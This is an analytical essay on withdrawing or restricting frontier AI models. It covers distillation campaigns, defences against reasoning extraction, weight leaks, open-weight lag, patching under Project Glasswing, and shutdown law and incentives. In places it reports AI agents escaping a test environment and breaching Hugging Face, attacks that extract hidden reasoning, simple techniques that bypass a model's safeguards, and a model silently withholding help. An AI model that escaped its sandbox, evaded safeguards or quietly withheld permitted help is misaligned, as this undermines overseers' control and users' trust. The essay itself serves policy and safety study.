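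Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. It lists models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after R1's release in January. DeepSeek may well have used those models for something later, and later versions of V3 might explain part of the list, but the agencies have combined different periods or different models. These errors don't refute the wider accusation, which agrees with what Anthropic reported, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for specifics.

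The most important disputed case for revocable access concerns Fable 5. In July, White House technology official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling it on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). The agencies repeated in September that Moonshot had used a significant amount of Fable data to train its Kimi K3 model. Researchers objected to the lack of evidence, and some pointed to technical innovations in K3 (Shen, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, 2026).

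When Kratsios made the accusation, Fable had been on sale for less than four weeks in total because of the June shutdown. That is enough time to collect millions of answers and use them in the last stages of training, but not to build a large model from scratch. Anthropic's September report mentions only one distillation case involving Fable, and it concerns Zhipu. Anthropic had good reason to report a successful attack by Moonshot on its best public model, so the omission is weak evidence against the government's account, although the agencies may have had information from other sources.

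All the accusers have something to gain. Anthropic, for example, argues that distillation makes Chinese progress look more independent than it is, and so strengthens the case for export controls on chips. The public evidence firmly establishes only that large networks collected a great many answers, and that Chinese AI companies were behind at least some of them.

### How much ability passes to the student?

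The clearest measurements come from cases where the teacher model is publicly known. In January 2025, DeepSeek published results from distilling its own R1 model into Qwen2.5-32B, a much smaller open-weight model, using about 800,000 examples. For comparison, it also trained the same starting model by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| | Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) |
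|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student trained on R1's answers | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Same starting model, no teacher | 47.0% | 55.0% |

The student came close to its teacher in mathematics and did far better than the model trained without a teacher. It gained less in science, perhaps because those questions depend more on factual knowledge, which a small model can store less of.

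A student model can sometimes learn from very few examples. In *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025), Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 questions and trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on Google Gemini's reasoning and answers. Training took 26 minutes on 16 high-end chips. The model's score on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 rose from about 8 correct to 15.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the student model must have learned most of what it needed beforehand, and the examples mainly taught it to reason at length. This suggests that a restricted model is easiest to distil when the student is already nearly good enough. Both experiments used problems with short answers that are easy to check, so they may provide little evidence about abilities like finding a subtle flaw in an operating system over many hours.

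OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published on 20 November 2026, includes a test closer to the abilities that worry developers. OpenAI trained copies of the same starting model on material from a teacher at the level of its Astra models. One copy learned from the teacher's exact reasoning, and another from only the summaries and final answers that customers normally see. The copy trained on the exact reasoning generally did better on cybersecurity tests, according to a Chinese news report, 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026).

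OpenAI then gave both students a little reinforcement learning. The student that had seen the full reasoning still led at the largest thinking budget the test allowed, but the other was slightly ahead at smaller budgets. Hiding the reasoning therefore gives some protection, though a modest amount of extra training can make up for part of what is missing. The comparison doesn't show how much a student gains from distillation overall, because both students learned from the teacher.

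OpenAI also found that material from purely defensive tasks taught skills that are useful for attack. Similarly, Anthropic reports from its own research that a student model can gain dangerous biological or cyber abilities even when the teacher's answers contain little about those subjects. Anthropic gives no figures, and both companies benefit from the conclusion. If they are right, blocking dangerous questions doesn't fully prevent a distiller from copying the dangerous ability, because the distiller can get part of it from answers about ordinary programming.

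Nobody outside the companies can say how much of Qwen's or Kimi's ability came from Claude. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that much of what people call distillation is a chain of steps that obscures the original model's contribution. For example, a team might use GPT to produce a first batch of data, train a small model on it to turn PDFs into clean text, and then use the small model to prepare a much larger dataset for training another model. Most of that final model's ability may come from the documents rather than from GPT.

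### What else does a student need?

The Frontier Model Forum notes that a student model's abilities depend partly on how many outputs the distiller can get and how much computing power the distiller has. The quality of the starting model matters too, because a student that can't follow the code in thousands of transcripts of a model breaking into a server would learn little from them.

A student trained only on transcripts also gets no practice recovering from its own errors, which differ from the teacher's. For long tasks, it needs environments to practice in, such as copies of real software projects where it can see the results of its actions. Teachers can help build these too. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to develop environments for reinforcement learning, and that Xiaomi used it to reconstruct developers' environments from transcripts of their work.

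A company that loses access to the teacher model loses its help with training as well as its answers. The company can't use the teacher model to grade the next round of training, explain why a run failed, or demonstrate a skill it forgot to collect examples of. Revoking access is most useful early, before the company knows which examples it needs.

Companies that already have strong models can make the best use of the outputs they have collected. A criminal group might lack the staff and computing power to train a capable student model, but it could use one that someone else trained and published.

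### Do the defences work?

Developers have put most of their recent effort into protecting their models' reasoning. OpenAI trains its models to recognise and refuse attempts to extract it, and checks their outputs, including instructions sent to other software, for leaked reasoning. Its newer models also discard earlier reasoning if a customer edits the conversation that produced it.

OpenAI tested these measures by having six AI models attack them. O’Shei (2026) reports in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* that the success rate for extracting reasoning from earlier in a conversation fell from 54.0% with GPT-6 Astra to 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra. According to 新智元, the rate for extracting reasoning from the current exchange fell from 22.9% to 0.9%.

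Those are large improvements, but an average can mislead because an attacker can choose the best technique. Anthropic describes one lab that sent more than 12,000 requests, each trying a different approach. Nearly all failed, and the lab then built a larger attack on the ones that had worked. If 0.2% of 12,000 techniques worked reliably, the attacker would have 24 to use. OpenAI turns the attacks it discovers into permanent tests, so the useful measure is how long a technique works before the company blocks it.

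Developers detect distillers by looking for patterns they share, such as tens of thousands of variations of one prompt, sent from hundreds of accounts and all aimed at the same narrow skill. The US agencies also recommend watching for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance. OpenAI's monitoring has led to bans of thousands of accounts a week, and sometimes tens of thousands. When Anthropic banned one of Alibaba's two main pools of accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to the other. Unless the developer can find the whole network, detection therefore mostly raises the distiller's costs.

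A developer can also alter the answers it gives to suspected distillers. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026), Ma, Yeoh and colleagues rewrite the teacher's reasoning before users see it, either to make it less useful for training or to plant a hidden mark that would later show up in the student. A mark wouldn't prevent distillation, but it could supply the evidence missing from disputes like the one over Kimi K3.

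Tests of such defences can be too optimistic. *The Distillation Game*, a 2026 paper, points out that these tests usually assume a passive student that learns equally from everything it receives. A student that gave more weight to the most useful examples recovered substantially more ability on two sets of mathematics problems, even against the best existing defences. The paper concludes that strong distillation remains difficult to stop.

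The US agencies recommend "subtly" altering the answers given to users suspected of distillation. A customer who is wrongly suspected can complain or go elsewhere if refused, but may act on medical or engineering advice that has been quietly degraded. The online post *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* raises this kind of objection to a different restriction, under which Fable silently held back help with developing frontier AI models. The post notes that Anthropic's classifiers have often flagged harmless requests. Anthropic's policy for suspected distillation is better, because it passes the request to a weaker model and tells the user.

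### A cut of 90 to 99%

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most encouraging figure so far. The company wrote in October that its new methods had cut the data harvested by distillers by around 90 to 99%, and called this early evidence. The figure covers only reasoning tokens. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that the number extracted was "10 to 100 times lower" than before. A distiller can still train on final answers or use Claude as a grader without extracting any reasoning.

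Any such estimate also depends on detecting distillers. If some have found a method that Anthropic can't detect, the "after" figure leaves out the outputs they collect, and the reduction looks larger than it was.

Even a real 99% cut would leave about 1.5 million of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges, nearly twice the number of examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1. An exchange may contain less than a complete worked example, and a distiller with fewer answers can't be as selective. But the defence would probably slow a large company down more than it would stop it.

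Anthropic's new rules also affect honest customers. Many developers' programs shorten a long conversation by rewriting its earlier parts, or change the available tools halfway through. Under the rules, such edits produce an error unless the customer lets Claude drop its earlier reasoning, and Anthropic warns that dropping it can significantly increase output tokens, which customers pay for. The rules first applied only to API accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, because Anthropic saw the most abuse from new accounts, but they cover every API account on Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Anthropic offers replacements for the most common kinds of edit, and says that leaving conversations unchanged can make them cheaper and faster.

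Hiding the reasoning helps protect a model against copying, but it can also make the model's misbehaviour harder to catch. O'Shei argues that the first sign of an agent going astray often appears in its chain of thought, and that customers who can't see it may let a bad process run for longer. The developer can still monitor the full reasoning, but customers know what they asked the agent to do, so they are sometimes better placed to notice that it is doing something else.

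### Would a short, vetted preview prevent distillation?

There is no public evidence that anyone has distilled a model while it was available only to vetted users. Anthropic said in September that it had seen no attempts on Mythos Preview or Mythos 5. This is reassuring about large campaigns, because millions of exchanges should stand out among a few hundred known organisations, but a smaller collection might go unnoticed. The Discord group had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and Anthropic hasn't published any log data on how many answers the group saved.

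In the earlier example of a two-week preview, 1,000 testers each use a model 20 times a day. Each tester would make 280 exchanges, so four of them could together collect the 1,000 examples that were enough for s1. Collecting the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used to distill R1 would take almost three times as many exchanges as the entire preview. A cap on each tester's use would therefore prevent distillation on that scale, but would not stop testers from collecting a small, carefully chosen set of examples.

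Vetted organisations can have much higher limits. At Mythos Preview's price of $125 per million output tokens, 800,000 answers of 5,000 tokens each would cost $500,000. Anthropic had set aside up to $100 million in free usage for its partners, enough for 200 times as many output tokens, ignoring input costs. So Project Glasswing's main protections against distillation were the choice of partners and the chance of noticing unusual use, since there was enough legitimate work to hide a good deal of copying. Products such as Claude Security, which return only a list of flaws and suggested fixes, give a distiller much less to train on.

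A short preview open to the public would offer little protection against distillation. At Alibaba's peak rate, a distiller could make 800,000 exchanges in under seven hours. In the three days before the June shutdown, it could have made about 9 million with Fable. Anthropic hasn't reported that anyone did. But by the time a developer finds a problem and withdraws a public model, a well-prepared distiller may already have the data it needs.

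Fable's safeguards held up in the one distillation attempt that Anthropic describes. Zhipu tried to distil Fable's cybersecurity abilities, gave up when the safeguards spoiled the results, and moved to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's leading model. Anthropic says that Zhipu's staff chose those models specifically because they judged the safeguards weaker. This is good evidence that blocking a subject can deter someone from distilling a model's abilities in it, though Zhipu still found other models to distil from.

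However, Fable is the public version of Mythos and uses the same underlying model. If dangerous abilities come with general reasoning, as OpenAI's and Anthropic's experiments suggest, someone who distils Fable's answers about ordinary code may acquire some of the abilities that Anthropic gives only to vetted users of Mythos, even if Mythos itself stays restricted.

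## How long does withdrawal keep a capability out of reach?

Withdrawal keeps a capability out of reach only temporarily, and how long depends on how well the developer guards the weights and how far ahead of its rivals it is. Anyone who copies the weights gets all of the model's ability at once, whereas distillation takes a lot of work and passes on only part of it. Even if nobody does either, rival developers tend to build a comparable model within months.

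### Leaked weights

On 24 February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and offered the weights to researchers, whose applications it approved case by case. About a week later someone posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites hosting copies, but by 10 March a programmer had published software that ran the smaller versions on a laptop. Meta could still reject new applicants, but they could now download the weights without its approval.

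In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a model called Miqu to Hugging Face. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. Miqu was a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model. A watermark can help a developer work out whose copy leaked, but it doesn't prevent people from running that copy.

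In both cases the developer had given the files to outsiders, so nobody had to break in. With hosted access, outsiders can use a model without receiving its files. The Discord group that got into Mythos Preview, for example, never held the weights, so Anthropic could still cut it off.

To steal a hosted model's weights, a thief has to get them out of the developer's network. A commonly used scale for rating defences, published by the research organisation RAND in 2024, has five levels. Level 3 should stop criminal gangs, and level 5 should stop the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which RAND thought no developer could yet do. Anthropic tightened its security in May 2025, mainly against non-state attackers. Its measures included requiring two people to approve sensitive access and capping how much data can leave the systems that hold the weights.

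The cap on transfer speed works because model weights are very large. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters, which would take up 753 gigabytes at one byte each. A thief could copy the file in about 13 minutes at a gigabyte per second, but would need almost nine days at a megabyte per second. If staff noticed and stopped the slower transfer within a day, the thief would have at most about 11% of the file.

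By 2026 developers also had to guard against their own models. The OpenAI agents that breached Hugging Face in July had first escaped their test environment. An equally skilled agent running on its developer's own machines may already be past some of the barriers an outside thief would face.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

Withdrawing a model is least effective when a rival model has public weights, because nobody can withdraw the rival. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by matching an open model to a closed one that performs similarly and comparing their release dates. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put GLM-5.2, the best open-weight model AISI had tested, 4 to 7 months behind. The gap had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

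Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects its similar estimates in *Open-weight models*. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, has also published estimates. The table compares them.

| Measured by | Open-weight model | Skill | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall | 8 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available since January 2026 | Overall | 4 months on average |
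| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Overall | 6 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Cybersecurity | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short cybersecurity tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long simulated attacks | 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Leading models | Reasoning about furniture assembly | 7 months |

The lag differs by skill, but the evidence is mixed on whether it is shorter or longer in cybersecurity. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier in cybersecurity than overall, whereas Epoch AI's figures suggest that open models are further behind there. The choice of test probably explains some of this disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private ones but only 4 to 6 months on public ones. Developers can train towards public tests, even by accident, so these tests may understate the lag.

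The same lag in months also leaves a larger capability gap when progress is faster. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that by February 2026 AISI estimated cyber capabilities were doubling every 4.7 months, down from an earlier estimate of eight months. At the newer rate, a model 6.5 months behind would have a little under 40% of the frontier's capability on that measure, compared with 57% at the older rate.

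### When did other models match Mythos Preview?

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to its first partners on 7 April 2026, and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that the version Anthropic gave its partners was well ahead of GPT-5.5 on harder tests. It estimated that this version was about seven months ahead of the previous trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Some people had concluded from early test results that GPT-5.5 was just as good. According to Epoch AI, this was because some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which GPT-5.5 came close to matching, and because several of the tests were too easy for both models to show a difference.

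GPT-5.6 was the first model to clearly match Mythos Preview. OpenAI began previewing it on 26 June, 80 days after Mythos Preview. SC Media reported that GPT-5.6 beat Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. OpenAI kept the model's strongest security abilities for vetted users, so most attackers gained little from it.

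Open-weight models took longer. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights later that month. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. In 41 ExploitBench tasks, it never achieved the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes, while the best models did so in 20.

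Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August. It planned to have vetted security partners test the model for about two weeks before it released the weights, a step nobody could reverse. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic on 29 September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests.

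It is less certain whether GLM-5.3 matches Mythos Preview. In Z.ai's own tests it scored 84.5% on CyberGym, just above Mythos 5, but Epoch AI considers that test essentially saturated. On ExploitBench it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5, and Mythos 5 is only modestly better than Mythos Preview at such work. Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* puts GLM-5.3 level with the closed frontier of six or seven months earlier. Counted from August, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. So GLM-5.3 can probably do the kind of work that worried Anthropic in April, but less reliably.

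### How much time can a shutdown buy?

Suppose rivals match a model m months after its release, and the developer shuts it down k months after release. The shutdown can keep the capability out of reach for at most m − k months, or not at all if k is larger than m. The table uses lags from the range that the three organisations measured.

| Rivals catch up after | Shutdown after 3 days | Shutdown after 3 months | Shutdown after 6 months |
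|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 3.9 months | 1 month | None |
| 6.5 months | 6.4 months | 3.5 months | 0.5 months |
| 8 months | 7.9 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The right value of m depends on whom the developer wants to keep out. A vetted bank could get a comparable model from OpenAI in under three months. An attacker who can't get past OpenAI's safeguards had to wait about five months for GLM-5.3, if that model counts as comparable. For someone who has stolen the weights, m is the date of the theft. A successful distillation campaign could also make m earlier.

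For the June shutdown, the time rivals needed to catch up should be counted from Mythos Preview on 7 April, because they were already trying to match it by the time Fable came out. Anthropic took the models offline 2.2 months after Mythos Preview. If it had never restored them, users of open-weight models would have gone without the capability for at most about another 2.8 months.

A long preview shortens the time that a later shutdown can keep a capability out of reach, because rivals keep catching up during the preview. If a developer spends two months on a preview and finds a serious problem one month after general release, k is three months. The preview still helps by keeping most attackers away from the model while it lasts.

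### What did defenders do with the head start?

Anthropic wanted Glasswing's partners to fix important software before attackers had a similar model. The partners had somewhat less than the 168 days of exclusive access that *The Oracle's Gambit* estimated would be best.

Anthropic's roughly 50 partners found flaws quickly. Anthropic reported that they had found more than 10,000 of high or critical severity by 22 May. Cloudflare alone found 2,000 bugs, including 400 of high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

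Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse. The next table shows what happened to the flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical.

| Stage, as of 22 May 2026 | Number |
|---|---|
| Flaws the model rated high or critical | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as real and high or critical | 1,094 |
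| Reported to the software's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Anthropic sometimes reported flaws without checking them first, at the maintainers' request, so some flaws in the later stages skipped an earlier one. The drop at the last stage is still large. Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks, but some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked it to send reports more slowly. Many reports were also recent, and more patches were on the way.

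Some months later, the situation had improved only a little. Writing for the security firm VulnCheck, Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, checked Anthropic's public records nearly five months into the project. Anthropic listed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 appeared in its disclosure ledger and 202 were marked as fixed, but its dashboard showed 421 fixed. Anthropic had updated the ledger only in occasional batches, which may explain part of the mismatch, but Garrity could not reconcile the figures. Among findings rated by both Claude and the maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51% that way.

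The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, reports 97 patches of any severity as of 22 May. If the dashboard's count of 421 is right, maintainers were adding about 22 patches a week. Anthropic expected its scans up to May to yield nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code. At 22 patches a week, fixing the remaining flaws would take about three years, even if every patch fixed a serious flaw.

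Companies fixing their own code can go much faster. Customers of Claude Security used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, about 700 a week. Opus 4.7 was generally available, so some of the benefit of the head start didn't depend on access to Mythos.

A patch also protects users only after it reaches them, and publishing it can show attackers where the flaw is. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) found that GLM-5.3 could turn published browser fixes into working attacks before users received the update. Defenders therefore need to write and distribute their fixes before a capable open-weight model becomes available.

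### Who gained from it?

The case for a head start is strongest for widely used software. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, an encryption library used on billions of devices, that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that prove a website is genuine. The maintainers have patched it, and everyone who installs the update benefits, including people outside Glasswing. AISI likewise regards the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare.

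Critics can reply that the chosen firms gained most. Anthropic promised $4 million to open-source security organisations, a small fraction of the free usage it offered Glasswing's participants. Large companies have engineers to fix the flaws they are told about, but volunteers may be unable to keep up. Two of the launch partners, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products, so early access may have given them an advantage over competitors as well as over attackers.

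The security expert Bruce Schneier doubted that Project Glasswing could give much of a head start. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he called it "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos is better at finding flaws than other models. Epoch AI's evidence partly supports him. Serious flaws reported by 21 large organisations rose to 262% above the 2025 level in May, but the free credits could explain much of that. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw that earlier tools had missed. However, Epoch AI found that it was much better than other models at turning flaws into attacks, the ability Anthropic had most reason to withhold.

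Nathan Lambert argued in autumn 2026 that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Mythos had leaked in April, since little had visibly changed in the month after GLM-5.3's weights came out. By 30 October a wave of serious flaws had come to light, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but was nervous about it. A quiet month is weak evidence, because attackers need time to find targets and build an operation. GLM-5.3 also arrived after the largest companies had spent months repairing their code, which they could not have done before an April leak. But so few repairs to open-source software were finished that the extra months can't explain much of the quiet there.

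### What a shutdown leaves behind

Even with no rival and no leak, users keep what the model has already made for them. An attack program keeps working until the target is repaired, even if the model that wrote it is offline. Ordinary files also remain usable, such as the simulation software that the Yemeni rocket developers had already built.

Lists of software flaws are especially likely to stay useful after a model is withdrawn. On 22 May, 455 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported were not yet known to be patched. If Anthropic had shut down Mythos Preview that day, anyone who had stolen the list could have kept using it until the flaws were patched. The shutdown would also have taken the model away from defenders who could use it to write those patches.

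Defenders also keep their patches, and the tools built around the model, after it is withdrawn. For example, Anthropic gives security teams a harness, which is software that directs Claude to map a codebase, search it for flaws and sort the results. An engineer or an attacker could adapt this kind of software to another model fairly easily.

A developer that withdraws a model because of misuse can still reduce the value of what people already got from it. It can search its logs for flaws that the model found for suspicious users and warn the owners of the affected software. If it keeps logs for 30 days, it would have to do this quickly.

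## Who should be able to switch a model off, and who pays for it?

When a developer withdraws a model, the people who relied on it bear much of the burden, whether or not the withdrawal prevents any harm. The burden depends on how long they have used the model and how easily they can replace it.

### What customers lost in June 2026

Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when Anthropic took it offline, but some software already depended on it. Netlify, a web hosting company, offers AI models to its customers through its AI Gateway service. Pingoru's *AI Gateway* (2026), a copy of Netlify's incident notice, records that requests to Fable were failing on 13 June. Netlify posted the notice at 08:25 UTC, more than six hours after Fable's users lost access. It marked the incident as resolved two days later, although Fable stayed offline until July.

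Anthropic's older models kept working, so many customers could switch to Claude Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might first have to check whether their contracts, data rules or industry regulations required a review of the replacement. Companies whose software automatically adopts the newest model were especially exposed, because they could come to depend on a model within hours of its release.

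Some public accounts of the damage are hard to check. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos-Class Fable Shutdown Raises Questions About Sovereignty and AI Continuity*, quotes the British MP Alistair Carns, who wrote that British hospitals had been piloting the model. The quoted post doesn't name a hospital, and a pilot of Fable could have been running for only three days. No public total of customers' losses exists. Withdrawing a model that businesses had used for a year would probably cost them far more than this shutdown did.

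Customers may have little right to compensation. Most contracts with AI providers contain broad terms allowing suspension for regulatory reasons, according to *Who pulls the plug* (2026) by the British law firm Mishcon de Reya. Anthropic apologised to its customers for the disruption.

### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o shows what can happen when people have used a model for longer. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Some users complained that the new model had disrupted their work. Others had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or confidant and said they were grieving. Within about a day, Sam Altman promised to restore GPT-4o for paying subscribers. He later said that suddenly removing models people relied on had been a mistake.

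OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after two weeks' notice. It said only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Free users could not choose it by then, so the figure understates how many people might have wanted it. Even 0.1% of ChatGPT's users could have been several hundred thousand people, and some of them protested again.

OpenAI did not present either removal as an emergency safety measure. But in April 2025 it had rolled back an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, and by the time it retired the model, several families had sued, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged relatives to kill themselves. OpenAI has contested such claims. If a model harms some people by making them depend on it, the users most at risk may also object most strongly to losing it. Protests are therefore poor evidence that a model was safe, even when they show that withdrawing it hurts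 people.

A developer can reduce the distress by giving notice, keeping the old model available for a while and helping people move their work. In an emergency, the developer may not have time to do any of this.

### Why a developer may wait too long

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public when it shut down Fable, and that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. The forecasting company FutureSearch estimated that the order cut the chance of Anthropic listing its shares by 21 May 2027 from about 88% to 78%. It expected the delay to come mainly from Anthropic having to explain to investors that the government could switch off its top product. A voluntary withdrawal might worry investors less, or it might look like an admission that the product was defective.

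A developer that takes a model offline pays its share of the cost immediately, while most of the benefit goes to people who would otherwise have been harmed. Suppose the developer discovers a flaw that could cause $10 billion of harm over the next two weeks. A two-week shutdown would prevent the harm but cost the developer $50 million and its customers $100 million. Counting everyone's losses, the shutdown is worthwhile if the chance of the harm is above 1.5%, since the combined cost of $150 million is 1.5% of $10 billion.

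The developer's own calculation depends on who pays.

| Share of the harm the developer would pay for | Who bears the customers' losses | Developer saves money by withdrawing if the chance of harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Customers | 5% |
| 10% | Developer | 15% |
| 100% | Customers | 0.5% |
| 100% | Developer | 1.5% |

In the first row, which is probably closest to present arrangements, a developer that cares only about money keeps the model running at a 3% risk, although society as a whole would be better off if it were switched off. Making the developer compensate its customers for a shutdown makes this problem worse on its own, even though it seems fair. Compensation works well only if the developer also pays for the harm it causes, and no company could pay for a large enough catastrophe.

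An insurance pool could compensate customers without making the developer pay more for each withdrawal. But if premiums rose after a withdrawal, developers would again have a reason to delay withdrawing a model, and if premiums didn't rise, careless developers would pay too little.

Developers care about more than money and have accepted some delays. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January to improve its security and alignment work. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that OpenAI disclosed that it had paused training its most capable models in September. Both decisions affected future products. Withdrawing a model already in use is harder, because customers notice at once and can move to a competitor.

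### What governments can order today

The European Union has the clearest legal power to withdraw a model. Under *Article 93* of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model restrict, withdraw or recall it. The Commission can also ask for milder measures to reduce a risk if its evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern.

The Commission has been able to enforce this since 2 August 2026. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) explains that a later amendment postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but enforcement against general-purpose models began on schedule. The Act uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses risks a fine, which the European Commission says can reach 3% of global annual turnover.

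The EU's AI Office, which enforces these rules, prefers to begin with informal talks about compliance. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* describes a further step, a structured dialogue in which a provider can offer commitments that the Commission then makes legally binding. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

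After OpenAI's agents caused several incidents, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier reminded developers on 11 September that the Commission could recall a model "in extreme cases", though he did not announce a recall. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents.

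The Commission's power to withdraw a model covers only the EU market, so the model could keep running elsewhere. The Commission also has to know about a problem before it can act. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face breach from a company blog post.

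The United States has no comparable law. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up voluntary testing before release. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order expressly rules out using these provisions to create a mandatory licence.

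According to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models* (2026), Representative Don Beyer objected that companies could still release powerful models. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) stressed that the scheme, though formally voluntary, sets up a lasting system for government review. Neither the testing nor the review includes a power to withdraw a released model.

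Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department got that result through export controls. Its directive covered only foreign nationals, so export controls are an unreliable way to switch off a model that poses a danger at home. A developer that had verified every user's nationality could have kept serving Americans, including any criminals among them, while cutting off a hospital in Canada.

State law mainly requires disclosure. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can seek financial penalties for violations. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that New York law also requires safety frameworks and system cards. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have made developers build in the ability to shut a model down completely, but the governor vetoed it in 2024. In June 2026 the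 law firm Pillsbury described a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would temporarily override some state AI laws.

### Developers know the system best

The best argument for leaving the decision to developers is that they have the logs, the engineers and the servers, so they can reproduce a fault and choose a remedy that fits it. Anthropic eventually dealt with the Amazon researchers' technique by training a classifier, which affected far fewer uses than a worldwide shutdown. A developer can also act on a suspicion at any hour, without first persuading an official who is unfamiliar with the system.

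Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that competition can also encourage caution. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He says those companies become much more interested in a practice after a few recruits have mentioned it. This is plausible for research and hiring, but it rests on Amodei's own account. An example of one company withdrawing a profitable model because a rival had done so would be much stronger evidence.

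Amodei doesn't think voluntary action is enough, because a single company that defects can put the public at risk. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, questions whether the industry should police itself at all, and points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race Amodei proposes to slow. A company in that position could sincerely want a slower pace and also benefit from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

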